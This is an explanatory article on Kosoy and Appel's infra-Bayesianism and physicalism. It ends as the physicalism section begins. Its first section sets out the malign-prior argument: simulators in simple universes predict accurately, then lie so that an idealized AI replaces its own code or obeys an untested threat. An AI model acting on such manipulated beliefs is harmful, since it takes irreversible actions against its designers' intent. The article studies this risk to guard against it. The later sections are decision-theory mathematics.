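# Infra-Bayesian and physicalist defences against malign hypotheses in idealized induction

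## How simulators could mislead an ideal reasoner

Infra-Bayesianism and infra-Bayesian physicalism are two linked proposals in the mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, developed them with Alexander Appel and others to repair the standard picture of an ideal reasoner, in which the reasoner considers every hypothesis that a computer could run and gives more credence to simpler ones. Infra-Bayesianism replaces the reasoner's single probability distribution with a set of distributions, called a credal set, and judges choices by the worst case in that set. Physicalism replaces hypotheses about the reasoner's own inputs with hypotheses about the whole universe. Under certain conditions, the standard reasoner would become almost certain that it lives in a simulation run by agents in another universe who want to steer it, and it would then do what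 those agents want. This is one of the faults that Kosoy and Appel want to remove.

### The Solomonoff prior and AIXI

The standard picture rests on a rule of prediction that Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. Suppose a reasoner has seen a string of bits and must predict the next one. Fix a programming language, and give every program in it the weight 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits, so that each extra bit halves the weight. The Solomonoff prior assigns to a string x the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

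M(x) = Σ 2^(−L(p)), where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Each program is a hypothesis about where the data come from. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) gives an example in which the data so far are 0101, and the ratio of M(01010) to M(01011) gives the odds that the next bit is 0. When that bit arrives, the programs that got it wrong drop out of the sum, and the rest keep their original relative weights. A program's running time does not affect its weight. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives both this definition and a second one, equal to it up to a constant factor, in which M is a weighted mixture of probability distributions, which allows hypotheses that involve chance.

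*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes that if some program generates the data, the number of wrong predictions the rule makes stays within a multiple of the data's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the data. Switching to a different programming language changes these lengths by at most a constant, though the constant can be large. No computer can carry out the sum in full, so the Solomonoff prior serves as an ideal for judging practical methods.

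AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an agent that plans with a version of this prior. Its hypotheses are environments, which are programs that take the agent's actions so far as input and output the next percept, made up of an observation and a reward. AIXI keeps every environment that fits the history so far, weights each by 2^(−L), and picks the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will also pick the best action at every later step. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) presents AIXI as a combination of Bayesian updating, Occam's razor in the form of the Solomonoff prior, and expected utility maximization.

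AIXI is a Cartesian agent, which means that a fixed boundary separates it from the world and its hypotheses concern only its own actions and observations. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suppose that the game is simulating him. AIXI cannot represent that somebody built it, or that an accident might destroy or alter it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) objects that AIXI also cannot represent a world containing a second AIXI, because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers.

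### Why physics needs a bridge rule

A Cartesian agent can only score hypotheses that assign probabilities to what it will observe. Physical theories describe particles, fields or strings, so they do not assign these probabilities on their own. For example, the equations of quantum field theory do not give a probability for the next frame from the agent's camera. To become a hypothesis for this agent, a physical theory needs a bridge rule, which specifies where in the physical world to read off the agent's observations and where its actions take effect.

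In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an episode of the AI-safety podcast AXRP, Kosoy explained to Filan why such rules take so many bits to specify. The equations of physics may be short and elegant, but the translation from quantum fields to what an eye sees when the head turns two degrees is, in her word, "monstrous". The rule has to specify which voltages in which piece of silicon count as a pixel. It also has to specify where the robot is, because the laws of physics don't distinguish one robot from another, or from a clump of dust in outer space. Singling out one place among 2^100 equally describable places takes 100 bits.

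The complexity of picking out the observations matters because it counts against the true hypothesis. Xu considers how to predict what a certain person will type next. One program could simulate the person's surroundings, another the whole Earth, and another the whole universe from its beginning. The last may well be the shortest, since the universe's initial conditions are simpler than the Earth's, but it still has to pick out the typing from the rest of the simulation, which is likely to be very complicated.

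A Cartesian agent and a physicist can therefore judge the simplicity of a hypothesis very differently. In Kosoy's example, somebody throws a towel over an AI's camera. One hypothesis is that ordinary physics holds until every pixel goes black, and then the fine-structure constant (which sets the strength of electromagnetism) changes. A physicist would dismiss this at once, because one camera's pixels should have no bearing on the laws of nature. But "every pixel is black" is a very short description for the Cartesian agent, so it treats the hypothesis as only slightly more complex than ordinary physics.

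### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made the argument about simulators in a 2016 blog post. He later retold it as a story in the comments on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a critique by Michael Cohen. In the story, the simulators are our descendants.

Some very short programs run entire universes. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have implemented it in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu guesses that a starting pattern from which intelligent life could develop would take another 8 bytes, and allows 2 more for a rule that turns the state of the grid into a string of output bits. With the shortest version of the game, the total is about 16 bytes. Xu's range for a universe with intelligent inhabitants is 10 to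 1,000 bytes. The program need not describe the inhabitants, because they arise during a very long computation, and the Solomonoff prior does not penalize long running times.

Some of these inhabitants study physics and find that their universe is extremely simple in a certain model of computation. In Christiano's story, the universe is a Turing machine with 22 states. They take this as a clue that they may exist inside someone's calculation of a universal prior, and that events in their universe may affect someone's predictions elsewhere. Even if they act on this idea with a probability of only 1 percent, singling out the histories in which they do adds only about 7 bits to the program.

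Next, the simulators choose whom to influence by looking for universes in which someone uses the Solomonoff prior to make an important decision. Christiano's original post, quoted in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, calls this first stage "getting our foot in the door". The selection gives the simulators an advantage known as the anthropic update. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* explains that they can take into account that their target feeds the string into an inductor with a particular prior. They can therefore ignore every string that nobody will use in this way, and every universe whose version of the prior gives their own universe little weight. Xu guesses that this leaves between one universe in a million and one in a billion, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important enough to influence. Together, these guesses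 imply an advantage of 30 to 40 bits.

The simulators must also choose where to write their output. A program that runs a universe must contain a rule for extracting output from it, and the simulators cannot see which rule applies to them. They can, however, work out which rules are short and which places they control. Xu suggests cells close to the starting pattern in the Game of Life, and Kosoy suggests the local equivalent of electron spins. Christiano's simulators try many options at once: they stage physics experiments at unprecedented energies, arrange matter in star-sized clumps, and build a quadrillion cameras. Only a tiny fraction of possible extraction rules will pick up any of this, but Christiano claims that a far smaller fraction picks up the feed of one particular camera, whose builders never thought about extraction rules. If physics were the Game of Life, a file on a hard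 drive would be a scattered and moving configuration of cells, and a rule for reading it would have to be much more complex.

If the target both predicts and acts, the simulators also have to receive its actions. In *Summary of the acausal attack issue for AIXI*, Appel has them watch one easily described location for incoming data and write their replies at another.

The simulators at first reproduce the target's observations exactly, perhaps for years, because a single false bit would eliminate their program. Meanwhile, cruder hypotheses make mistakes and are eliminated. Then, when they choose, the simulators make the simulation depart from reality in a way that leads the target to do something irreversible. A program like this, which predicts well until someone else would gain from a false prediction, is called a malign hypothesis.

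According to Xu, such a program contains the laws of a universe and an extraction rule, and the decision to lie comes from people who live in that universe. The program therefore doesn't need an explicit instruction to "tell the truth for N bits, then lie", which one might expect to make it longer than an honest program.

### How many bits the simulators save

It remains puzzling that describing a universe, its simulators and their simulation of our world could take fewer bits than describing our world alone. Xu compares this to a version of Python in which the interpreter ignores any letter outside quotation marks unless it is typed ten times in a row. The shortest way to write almost any program in this language is to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and pass it to "exec", the command that runs quoted text as code, even though this adds a step.

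According to Appel, the saving comes from the bridge rule. The simulators need only be simpler than the target universe and the bridge rule together. An honest program must spell out the bridge rule in full, whereas the simulators work it out themselves by asking where in the target universe the influential decisions occur and what the machine that makes them can see. Because they derive the rule during their computation, it adds nothing to the program's length. Wyeth, in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, reduces the question roughly to whether the physics of the simulators' universe takes more bits to specify than a pointer to the particular predictor in ours.

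An illustrative budget, with invented numbers, shows how much hangs on the answer. Let the physics of our universe cost 300 bits and the bridge rule to one AI's sensors 200, so that the true hypothesis costs 500. Let the malign hypothesis cost 400 in all: the simulators' physics, the rule for extracting output, and whatever it takes to single out this target among the others they are interested in. The prior odds are then

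2^(−400) / 2^(−500) = 2^100,

or about 1.3 × 10^30 to 1 in favour of the simulation. Kosoy used the same saving of 100 bits when she described the argument to Filan. Observation does nothing to correct these odds as long as the simulators report the truth, because both programs predict every bit correctly and neither loses weight.

If the honest program were instead the shorter one by 100 bits, the simulators could shift the reasoner's probabilities only in about the thirtieth decimal place. Nobody has measured either length, and critics dispute that the malign program is shorter. Appel himself raises another difficulty. There are few simple universes and vastly many complicated ones, so simulators in the simple universes cannot give much attention to each complicated one, and should overlook a typical one. He answers that a universe in which an AIXI-like agent is about to shape the future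 is not typical, and would attract far more attention than others of the same complexity.

### Why the lie comes to light too late

Once the simulation departs from reality, the next observation refutes the malign program, and the true program takes its place. In the budget above, the reasoner had given that observation a probability of roughly 2^(−100).

All of this is consistent with Solomonoff's guarantee. When a 500-bit program generates the data, the reasoner's total surprise over all time, measured as the sum of −log₂ of the probabilities it gave to what happened, cannot exceed 500 bits. One such departure uses up 100 of them, which leaves room for four more. The guarantee does not limit how much damage a single mistake can cause.

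Kosoy's example of such a mistake is an AI that replaces itself. The simulators arrange their world so that something wonderful happens if the AI swaps its own code for a program of their choosing, and something horrible happens if it does not. When the AI makes the swap in the real world, the wonderful thing does not happen. The old AI would have drawn the right conclusion from that, but the new program has already replaced it.

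A system that only predicts is open to the same trick if people act on its predictions. *Some problems with making induction benign* describes such a case, in which a person in a sealed room will think for a year and then produce the continuation of a stream of bits. Humans give the stream to an inductor and ask for the result in advance. Suppose that the simulators supply a false result, such as a design for a machine that serves their ends, and the humans build it the same week. The malign hypothesis loses all its weight when the person produces a different result, but that happens eleven months after the machine is built.

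Simulators can use a given falsehood only once against a predictor, but an agent that chooses its own actions may never discover it. The agent's hypotheses also predict the results of actions it does not take, and no observation tests those predictions. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that action A really brings a reward of 0.2 and action B a reward of 0.9, and that the simulators want the agent to choose A. In their simulation, A brings 0.2 and B brings nothing. At odds of 2^100 to 1 in favour of the simulation, the agent values B at practically zero and chooses A. It receives 0.2, as both hypotheses predicted, so the odds do not change and it chooses A again. Trying B once would expose the lie, but the agent expects almost nothing from B and so has no reason to try it. Filan described the general form of this attack, in which the simulators prescribe an exact policy and attach a terrible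 outcome to any deviation from it. An agent that obeys never tests the threat, so the simulators can keep it in force indefinitely.

### What each side must know about the other

The simulators' task is demanding. They must understand their own physics well enough to guess how an outside program might extract output from it, and Christiano grants that they never get feedback on their guesses. They must know which versions of the Solomonoff prior other civilizations use and for what decisions. They must also simulate the target's history closely enough to reproduce its sensor readings up to the decisive moment, which takes enormous computing power. Wyeth adds that they must care a good deal about universes they can never visit, and probably must evolve fairly early in their own, since a pointer to a very late time could take many bits.

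A literal Solomonoff reasoner doesn't need to know anything about the simulators, because it runs every program, including theirs, and the output contains their lies. No real machine can run every program, so a realistic reasoner that takes the simulation hypothesis seriously has to estimate what the simulators want without running their universe. It would need a theory that Kosoy calls metacosmology, the study of which simple universes give rise to intelligent life and what kinds of minds and civilizations appear in them.

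She illustrates it with a parable in a review attached to *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Seven wizards summon a being of godlike intelligence, the Holy One, to save their world. The being has no memories and a strong wish to help whoever summoned it. It soon masters the laws of the wizards' world, but wonders why it is the Holy One and not a milkmaid or some water in the sea. Those laws don't explain this, but metacosmology does, because many simple universes contain civilizations with a motive to simulate exactly this point of view. The Holy One concludes that these simulators are its true summoners, estimates their desires, and sets out to fulfil them.

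Kosoy concludes from the parable that the details of Solomonoff's formula matter little. She argues that the attack requires a bias toward simple explanations, hypotheses in Cartesian form, and enough reasoning power to work out metacosmology. Any capable agent needs the bias. A reasoner too weak for metacosmology would be safe from the simulators, but she considers it dangerous to rely on that weakness because it disappears as systems improve. She therefore expects any robust defence to give up the Cartesian form, as physicalism does. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, though he guesses that the prior is not malign in practice.

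Both of Kosoy's proposals belong to her learning-theoretic agenda, which aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. With such a theory, researchers could prove within a model that an AI design pursues the goals its users intend, much as cryptographers prove a protocol secure under explicit assumptions. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* starts from AIXI and lists its defects. No machine can run AIXI. It is not guaranteed to learn to act well in a particular environment, partly because environments may contain traps, states that the agent can enter by mistake and never leave. Its goals can refer only to its own observations. It treats its own viewpoint as privileged in the universe, which causes the trouble with bridge rules. And its hypotheses generally don't include the real environment, a problem learning theorists call nonrealizability. Kosoy regards this last defect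 as the main obstacle to analysing the simulators formally, since they inhabit universes that a realistic reasoner could never compute. Infra-Bayesianism is her attempt to deal with it.

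## The case for beliefs judged by their worst case

Most mathematical results about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards how to act, assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Kosoy told Filan (2021) that infra-Bayesianism is meant to explain what happens without this assumption, when the world is more complex than any of the agent's models.

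### Why the true world is missing from the prior

An agent that runs on a real computer must compute the predictions of every hypothesis it considers, so each hypothesis must take less computation than the agent as a whole. But the world contains the agent, so a complete model of the world would include a complete model of the agent, and running that would take as much computation as the agent itself. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, calls this limit irreflexivity. It also means that two agents cannot both have perfect models of each other, though a strong agent may have a perfect model of a weaker one. The Solomonoff reasoner avoids the limit only because it is uncomputable.

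A commenter on Gelb's post doubted that a learner must be able to simulate whatever it learns about, and gave the example of a black box that takes in graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. The box returns either the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to one another, or the size of the largest group with no joined pair. Both numbers are very hard to compute for large graphs, yet one query reveals which one the box returns. If the input is n points with every pair joined, the output is n in the first case and 1 in the second. A reply accepts the example but calls such cases contrived. The learner would need a class of hypotheses that a designer could specify and a computer could feasibly learn, and that class would have to include an exact description of the real universe.

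The best-known Bayesian guarantee is the merging-of-opinions theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. It applies only if the prior gives the true environment positive probability, however small. The agent's predictions of what will happen under the policy it is following then converge to the true probabilities. Mathematicians have found substitute guarantees for priors that exclude the truth, but these assume that the environment is ergodic, which roughly means that it settles into a stable statistical pattern. Kosoy considers this assumption too strong because physical systems settle in that way only at thermodynamic equilibrium, after everything interesting has happened.

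Gelb uses coin flips to show that a wrong prior can be harmless or ruinous. Suppose an agent believes that a coin has some fixed bias and considers every bias equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. If the flips alternate between heads and tails, the agent settles on 1/2. It misses the pattern, but no fixed bias would do better. Now suppose the flips come in runs of doubling length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After the four heads, the agent has seen five heads in seven flips, so it gives heads a probability of 2/3, but the next eight flips are all tails. However much data the agent gathers, at the end of every run it still gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that will not occur at all in the next run.

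### The even and odd bits

Kosoy's main example is an infinite sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0, while the odd-numbered bits come from a process too complex for the agent to model. Ideally, the agent would learn the rule for the even bits and give up on the odd ones. But a Bayesian may fail to learn that rule, because each of its hypotheses must also assign probabilities to the odd bits, and a hypothesis that is right about the even bits can lose credence for predicting the odd bits badly.

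For example, suppose the agent starts with two equally probable hypotheses. The first says that every even-numbered bit is 0 and each odd-numbered bit is 1 with probability 0.99. The second says that every bit is a fair coin toss. Among the first 40 bits, the 20 even-numbered ones are all 0, and the 20 odd-numbered ones are half 0 and half 1. The first hypothesis assigned this sequence a probability of 0.99^10 × 0.01^10, or about 9 × 10^(−21). The second assigned it 2^(−40), or about 9 × 10^(−13). The odds are now about 100 million to 1 in favour of the second hypothesis, so the agent assigns a probability of about 1/2 to the next even-numbered bit being 1, even though all the previous ones were 0.

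A Bayesian designer could repair this case by adding a third hypothesis, that the even bits are 0 and the odd bits are fair coin tosses. That hypothesis would win here, but the designer has to know in advance which parts of the world are predictable. The repair also fails if a rival hypothesis gains more on the odd bits than it loses on the even ones.

Kosoy traces the trouble to what she calls a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". Every hypothesis that a computable Bayesian can use is cheap to compute, so the agent is certain that the world is cheap to compute, and it is wrong. An infra-Bayesian relies on a weaker assumption, which is that the world has some simple properties that an agent can exploit. For the bit sequence, its hypothesis is a set of distributions:

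C = {P : P(every even bit is 0) = 1}.

This set contains every distribution that satisfies the rule, whatever probabilities it assigns to the odd bits, so no sequence of odd bits can contradict the hypothesis, even one that no computer could generate.

### Credal sets, maximin and Murphy

C is a credal set, a closed and convex set of probability distributions. "Closed" means that it contains its limit points. "Convex" means that if two distributions belong to the set, so does every weighted average of them. Convexity is a natural condition, because someone who considers two distributions possible should also allow for a lottery that picks between them. When there are two possible outcomes, a credal set is an interval of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn of 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. An observer who knows nothing more has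 Knightian uncertainty about the next colour, and her interval for red runs from 0 to 1. If she learns that at most 25 balls are red, the upper end falls to 0.25.

To choose how to act, the agent considers policies, which are complete plans for what to do after every possible history. Each member μ of the credal set now describes an environment, and together with a policy π it determines an expected utility E[U | μ, π]. The agent values a policy by the lowest of these figures,

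V_C(π) = min over μ in C of E[U | μ, π],

and chooses the policy π* for which V_C is highest. This is the maximin rule. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the 2020 post in which Appel (writing as Diffractor) and Kosoy set out the theory, describe it as a game against an adversary named Murphy, who sees the agent's policy and then picks the worst environment in the set. The agent need not believe that Murphy exists. He is a way of picturing the minimum in the formula, and in a world without enemies the agent will usually do better than the formula indicates.

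The rule comes with a guarantee. If the true environment μ* belongs to C, then

E[U | μ*, π*] ≥ V_C(π*),

because the minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at any one of its members. The proof takes one line. Its practical importance comes from the condition, which is much easier to meet than the Bayesian one. The agent does not need to have the true environment as a separate hypothesis or to know how to compute it. It only needs a set broad enough to include the truth and narrow enough for the worst case to be worth something.

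In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind, for small problems in which the agent's actions do not change the state of the world. In one test, it repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. An unknown mechanism resets each machine's chance of a payout every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always plays the second machine because its lowest possible chance is higher, so it can count on an average of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent must choose a prior over the payout chances before acting, and some priors lead it to the first machine. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would have led it to the second.

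Maximin is not the only rule for choosing with a set of distributions, so a critic may ask why the agent should be so pessimistic. A reply in the discussion *Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy* justifies using the worst case by the aim of proving lower bounds on what an agent will achieve. It also mentions an unpublished theorem that any such lower bound has an infra-Bayesian formulation. If that is right, maximin adds no pessimism beyond what wanting guarantees already involves. The argument will not persuade someone who would accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for a better average.

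### What averaging over the set would lose

Filan asked Kosoy what would go wrong if the agent simply averaged over the credal set. She replied that it is unclear what an average over a convex set means in an infinite-dimensional space. Her main objection is that any average is a single distribution, so the agent becomes a Bayesian again and loses its guarantee for every environment that the average does not fit. In Ellsberg's urn, a uniform average gives red a probability of 1/2. An agent that averages will accept a bet on red that wins 1.10 dollars or loses 1 dollar, because it expects to gain 5 cents. If the urn contains only black balls, the agent loses a dollar every time. The maximin agent declines the bet because the worst case is a loss of 1 dollar.

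Gelb develops this into a thought experiment in which the adversary is real. There are two yes-or-no questions, each with a fifty-fifty chance of either answer, independently of the other. A powerful predictor named Omega picks one of them and offers a bet on it at the same odds of 1.10 to 1. Omega is good at predicting both the true answers and how its opponent will bet. Bob is a Bayesian who assumes, reasonably, that his bet doesn't influence the true answer. Whatever probability p he gives to "yes" once he hears the question, either p or 1 − p is at least 1/2, so one of the two bets always has an expected gain of at least 5 cents. Bob can therefore never refuse. But his chance of being right on both questions is only 1/4. The rest of the time Omega can pick a question that he will get wrong, and his average result is

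1/4 × 1.10 − 3/4 × 1 = −0.475 dollars per round.

Gelb's infra-Bayesian, Ingrid, agrees that each answer has a probability of 1/2, but her credal set includes every way Omega could choose the question. For any pattern of bets, the set contains a distribution under which she loses on average. Refusing is worth exactly 0 under every distribution in the set, so she refuses.

An infra-Bayesian agent can behave just like a Bayesian one. According to the discussion *Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy*, if the agent has random bits that the environment cannot predict, its behaviour is the equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game against Murphy. An equilibrium strategy is a best response to the opponent's strategy, so the same behaviour is optimal under some Bayesian prior. However, that prior will generally be different for agents with different utility functions.

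Kosoy counts the theory's handling of Newcomb's problem among its successes. In this problem, Omega fills a closed box with a million dollars if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and leaves it empty if it predicts that the agent will also take a second box holding 1,000 dollars. The agent can't include a simulation of Omega among its hypotheses, but it can use a set of two environments, one for each prediction, with the rule that a false prediction brings infinite reward. Murphy then never picks an environment in which Omega is wrong. Taking one box has a worst case of a million dollars and taking both has a worst case of 1,000, so the agent takes one. The agent never observes anything that contradicts the infinite reward, because Omega never errs. In a later and tidier form of the theory, a false prediction instead leads to an empty set of distributions, which represents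 an impossible event. The method fails for a version with a transparent box, in which the outcome depends on what the agent would do on seeing the box full. If Omega leaves the box empty, the agent never sees it full, so the prediction is never tested. Kosoy's fixes include adding a little random noise to the agent's actions, which she finds "a little hacky".

### Updating without abandoning the plan

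All of this concerns policies chosen in advance, but an agent that learns also needs a rule for revising its beliefs. Economists want such a rule to be dynamically consistent, meaning that after seeing some evidence, the agent still wants to do what it had planned to do in that case. According to Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, dynamic consistency is the primary justification for Bayes' rule when an agent has a single prior. The natural generalization to a set of priors is to apply Bayes' rule to each one separately, but this can make an agent abandon its plan.

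An example from Diffractor and Vanessa, with one payoff changed, shows how. Somebody tosses a fair coin, and the agent sees the result and says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty between two worlds. In the Copy world, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the Reverse world, it gets 0.5 after tails whatever it says. After heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0.1 for saying "heads". If the agent does not randomize, it has four possible plans:

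| Plan | Expected reward in Copy | Expected reward in Reverse | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Name the other side | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Maximin recommends always saying "tails". Suppose the coin then comes up heads. This had probability 1/2 in both worlds, so after updating each separately the agent is still uncertain between them. Saying "heads" now brings 1 in Copy and 0.1 in Reverse, with a worst case of 0.1. Saying "tails" brings 0 in Copy and 1 in Reverse, with a worst case of 0. The agent therefore says "heads". In effect it has switched to the second plan in the table, and the reward it can count on has dropped from 0.5 to 0.3.

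The agent that updates separately made this mistake because, once heads came up, it stopped counting the point it would have earned on tails. Its plan in Copy was a hedge, because the full point "tails" would have earned if the coin had come up tails made up for earning nothing on heads. The agent also behaves as if Murphy could pick a world again after seeing the coin. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, a paper in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, studies similar games against a bookie who chooses a distribution from the set. It finds that if the bookie chooses before the agent moves, the equilibrium gives the worst-case rule, but conditioning on the evidence is not always the best response.

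Infra-Bayesianism solves this by storing two further numbers with each distribution. Its basic object is an affine measure, or a-measure: a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale factor and b is a constant. Its value for a reward function f is λ·E_μ[f] + b, and the agent still takes the lowest value over the whole set. When the agent observes an event L, each pair changes as follows:

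(λμ, b) → (λμ restricted to L, b + λ·E_μ[reward in the cases outside L]).

The total weight left in the first part records how probable the evidence was under the distribution. The constant records the expected reward from the branches that did not occur, given what the agent would have done in them.

In the example, both worlds start with λ = 1 and b = 0, and the agent plans to say "tails" if the coin lands tails. When it lands heads, λ falls to 0.5 in both worlds, while b rises to 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse. Saying "heads" is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 in Copy and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.3 in Reverse, so its worst case is 0.3. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse, so its worst case is 0.5. These figures match the table, so the agent keeps to its plan. A last step rescales all values so that a certain reward of 0 is worth 0 and a certain reward of 1 is worth 1. This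 turns the worst cases of 0.3 and 0.5 into 0.1 and 0.5, without changing their order.

The scale factor matters when the distributions disagree about how likely the evidence was. If one gave it a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.01, updating them separately would discard that 50 to 1 ratio. The scale factor preserves the ratio, but without the constant, the second distribution could contribute at most 0.01 to the value of any policy after the update, so it would nearly always look like the worst case. The agent would then give most attention to the distribution that had predicted the evidence worst. The constant prevents this by adding back the value that the second distribution expected from the 99 percent of cases where the evidence does not occur.

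This consistency makes the right update depend on the agent's utility function and on what the agent would have done in situations that never arose, which Kosoy acknowledges is odd. Bayes' rule needs neither. According to *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity*, an experimental economics study, agents who are not neutral towards this kind of uncertainty must give up either dynamic consistency or consequentialism, the principle that only what can still happen should matter. Infra-Bayesianism gives up consequentialism, as does Hanany and Klibanoff's rule, which applies Bayes' rule to only some of the priors, chosen partly by the agent's preferences and the choices it faces.

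In *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993), the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed ways of updating sets of priors. Kosoy told Filan that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already considered a rule equivalent to hers, stated as an ordering of policies. In her view, the new parts are the formulation in terms of a-measures, the link to reinforcement learning and its regret bounds, and the application to problems like Newcomb's.

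Kosoy and Appel call a set of a-measures that meets certain conditions an infradistribution. The simplest kind is a credal set. Kosoy prefers to think of an infradistribution as a rule for assigning values to bets. An ordinary expectation is linear, so an even mixture of two bets is worth the average of the two. An infradistribution can give the mixture a higher value. With Ellsberg's urn, a dollar bet on either red or black is worth nothing in the worst case, but half a dollar on each is worth 50 cents for certain.

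### Learning with many sets

An agent that assumed the worst about everything would be useless, since in the worst case it has a fatal stroke in the next few seconds whatever it does. Kosoy's answer is that an infra-Bayesian has many hypotheses, each a credal set, and an ordinary prior over them. One of these sets can put a ceiling on the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis holds. If the sets C_1, C_2 and so on have prior weights w_1, w_2 and so on, the value of a policy is

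V(π) = Σ w_i V_{C_i}(π).

Murphy picks the worst member of each set, and the agent averages the resulting values using the prior weights. The agent can get the same value by merging the sets first and then taking the minimum over the merged set. The merged set contains every distribution formed by averaging one member from each original set with the same weights. The two methods agree because Murphy's choice in one set does not restrict his choice in another.

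A hopeless hypothesis adds the same amount to this sum for every policy, so it does not affect the agent's choice. Suppose the agent gives 95 percent probability to an ordinary game and 5 percent to a world in which anything can happen, including a meteor strike that reduces every policy's utility to 0. The value of a policy is then 0.95 times its value in the ordinary game, so the agent plays as if the meteor did not exist. If the agent instead had Knightian uncertainty about which world it was in, every policy would have a worst case of 0 and the agent would have no reason to prefer any of them. A hypothesis in which only certain policies lead to disaster can still affect its choice, and the simulators' threats take that form.

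Kosoy suggests a way for an agent to put probabilities on sets even if it cannot put them on worlds. The agent starts from a simplicity prior over detailed hypotheses that nobody could compute, then replaces each hypothesis with a set that contains it and is easy to work with, giving the set the same weight. *Crisp supra decision processes* describes one way to do this, which is to merge many states of a detailed model into one and use a credal set to cover what may happen next. The agent can then ignore the exact dynamics and still have a guarantee about its performance in the full model.

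Kosoy and Appel now recommend *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a series of posts by Gelb, as an introduction in place of their own. It measures learning by regret. Against one hypothesis C, the regret of a policy is

Reg_C(π) = max over π′ of V_C(π′) − V_C(π),

the difference between the best worst-case value that any policy could have and the value this one has. Infra-Bayesian regret is the average of these figures, weighted by the prior. A class of hypotheses is learnable if some way of choosing policies brings the regret against every hypothesis in the class down to zero as the agent gives more and more weight to the distant future. If a countable class is learnable and the prior gives every member some weight, then an agent that maximizes V(π) will learn it. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, have since worked out a general theory of how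 fast such regret can fall. Traps can still make a class unlearnable, and Kosoy treats them as a separate problem.

An agent can have zero regret in this sense and still do worse than it could in the actual world. In the test with two slot machines, suppose that the first happens to pay with probability 0.7 in every round and the second with 0.4. The infra-Bayesian keeps playing the second and earns an average of 0.3 less per round than it would on the first. Its infra-Bayesian regret is still zero, because no policy can guarantee more when the chances can change at any time. Aryal and colleagues defend this behaviour by arguing that an adversary could make the first machine look attractive and then lower its payout once the agent switched. If the credal set instead described machines whose chances never change, the agent could learn from past payouts.

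They also tested an infra-Bayesian agent that combines the two kinds of uncertainty. One machine pays out with probability 0.7 and the other with 0.3. In risky worlds, the player may also lose 1,000 points when choosing the better machine. The agent has an ordinary prior over which machine is better, but Knightian uncertainty over whether the world is risky. When 99 percent of worlds were risky, its median regret, measured in the usual way against a player who knows the true world, was 9.6. A Bayesian with the correct prior did equally well. A Bayesian that gave risky worlds a probability of 1 percent had a median regret of about 610 and a catastrophe rate of 65 percent, compared with 4 percent for the other two. When only 1 percent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian had a median regret of 39.6, equivalent to choosing the worse machine 99 times, while a Bayesian with the correct prior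 had 0.4.

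## How a physicalist agent finds itself in the universe

An infra-Bayesian agent can still be Cartesian. If its credal sets contain environments, which specify what it will observe after each action, a physical theory needs a bridge rule before it can become one of the agent's hypotheses. In November 2021, Kosoy and Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that needs no bridge rule. Its hypotheses describe the whole universe from outside, in whatever terms suit the physics. The agent knows its own source code, and it works out from each hypothesis whether the universe runs that code and on what inputs. If the hypothesis is true, the agent will observe those inputs.

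This plan requires a definition of what it means for a universe to run a program. Kosoy and Appel use a counterfactual test, under which a universe runs a program if the universe would look different had the program given a different output. For example, the display of a calculator that has just multiplied 7 by 9 depends on the product, while a stone next to it would look the same whatever the product was. A list of which voltages count as which bits would not work as a definition, because it would itself be a bridge rule.

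### Computational universes and physical states

The test makes sense only if the agent can be uncertain about a program's output, even though that output is mathematically determined. Standard probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes an agent that knows the laws and initial conditions of its universe but can work out their consequences only very roughly. An ideal Bayesian cannot be in this position, because it knows everything that follows from its beliefs.

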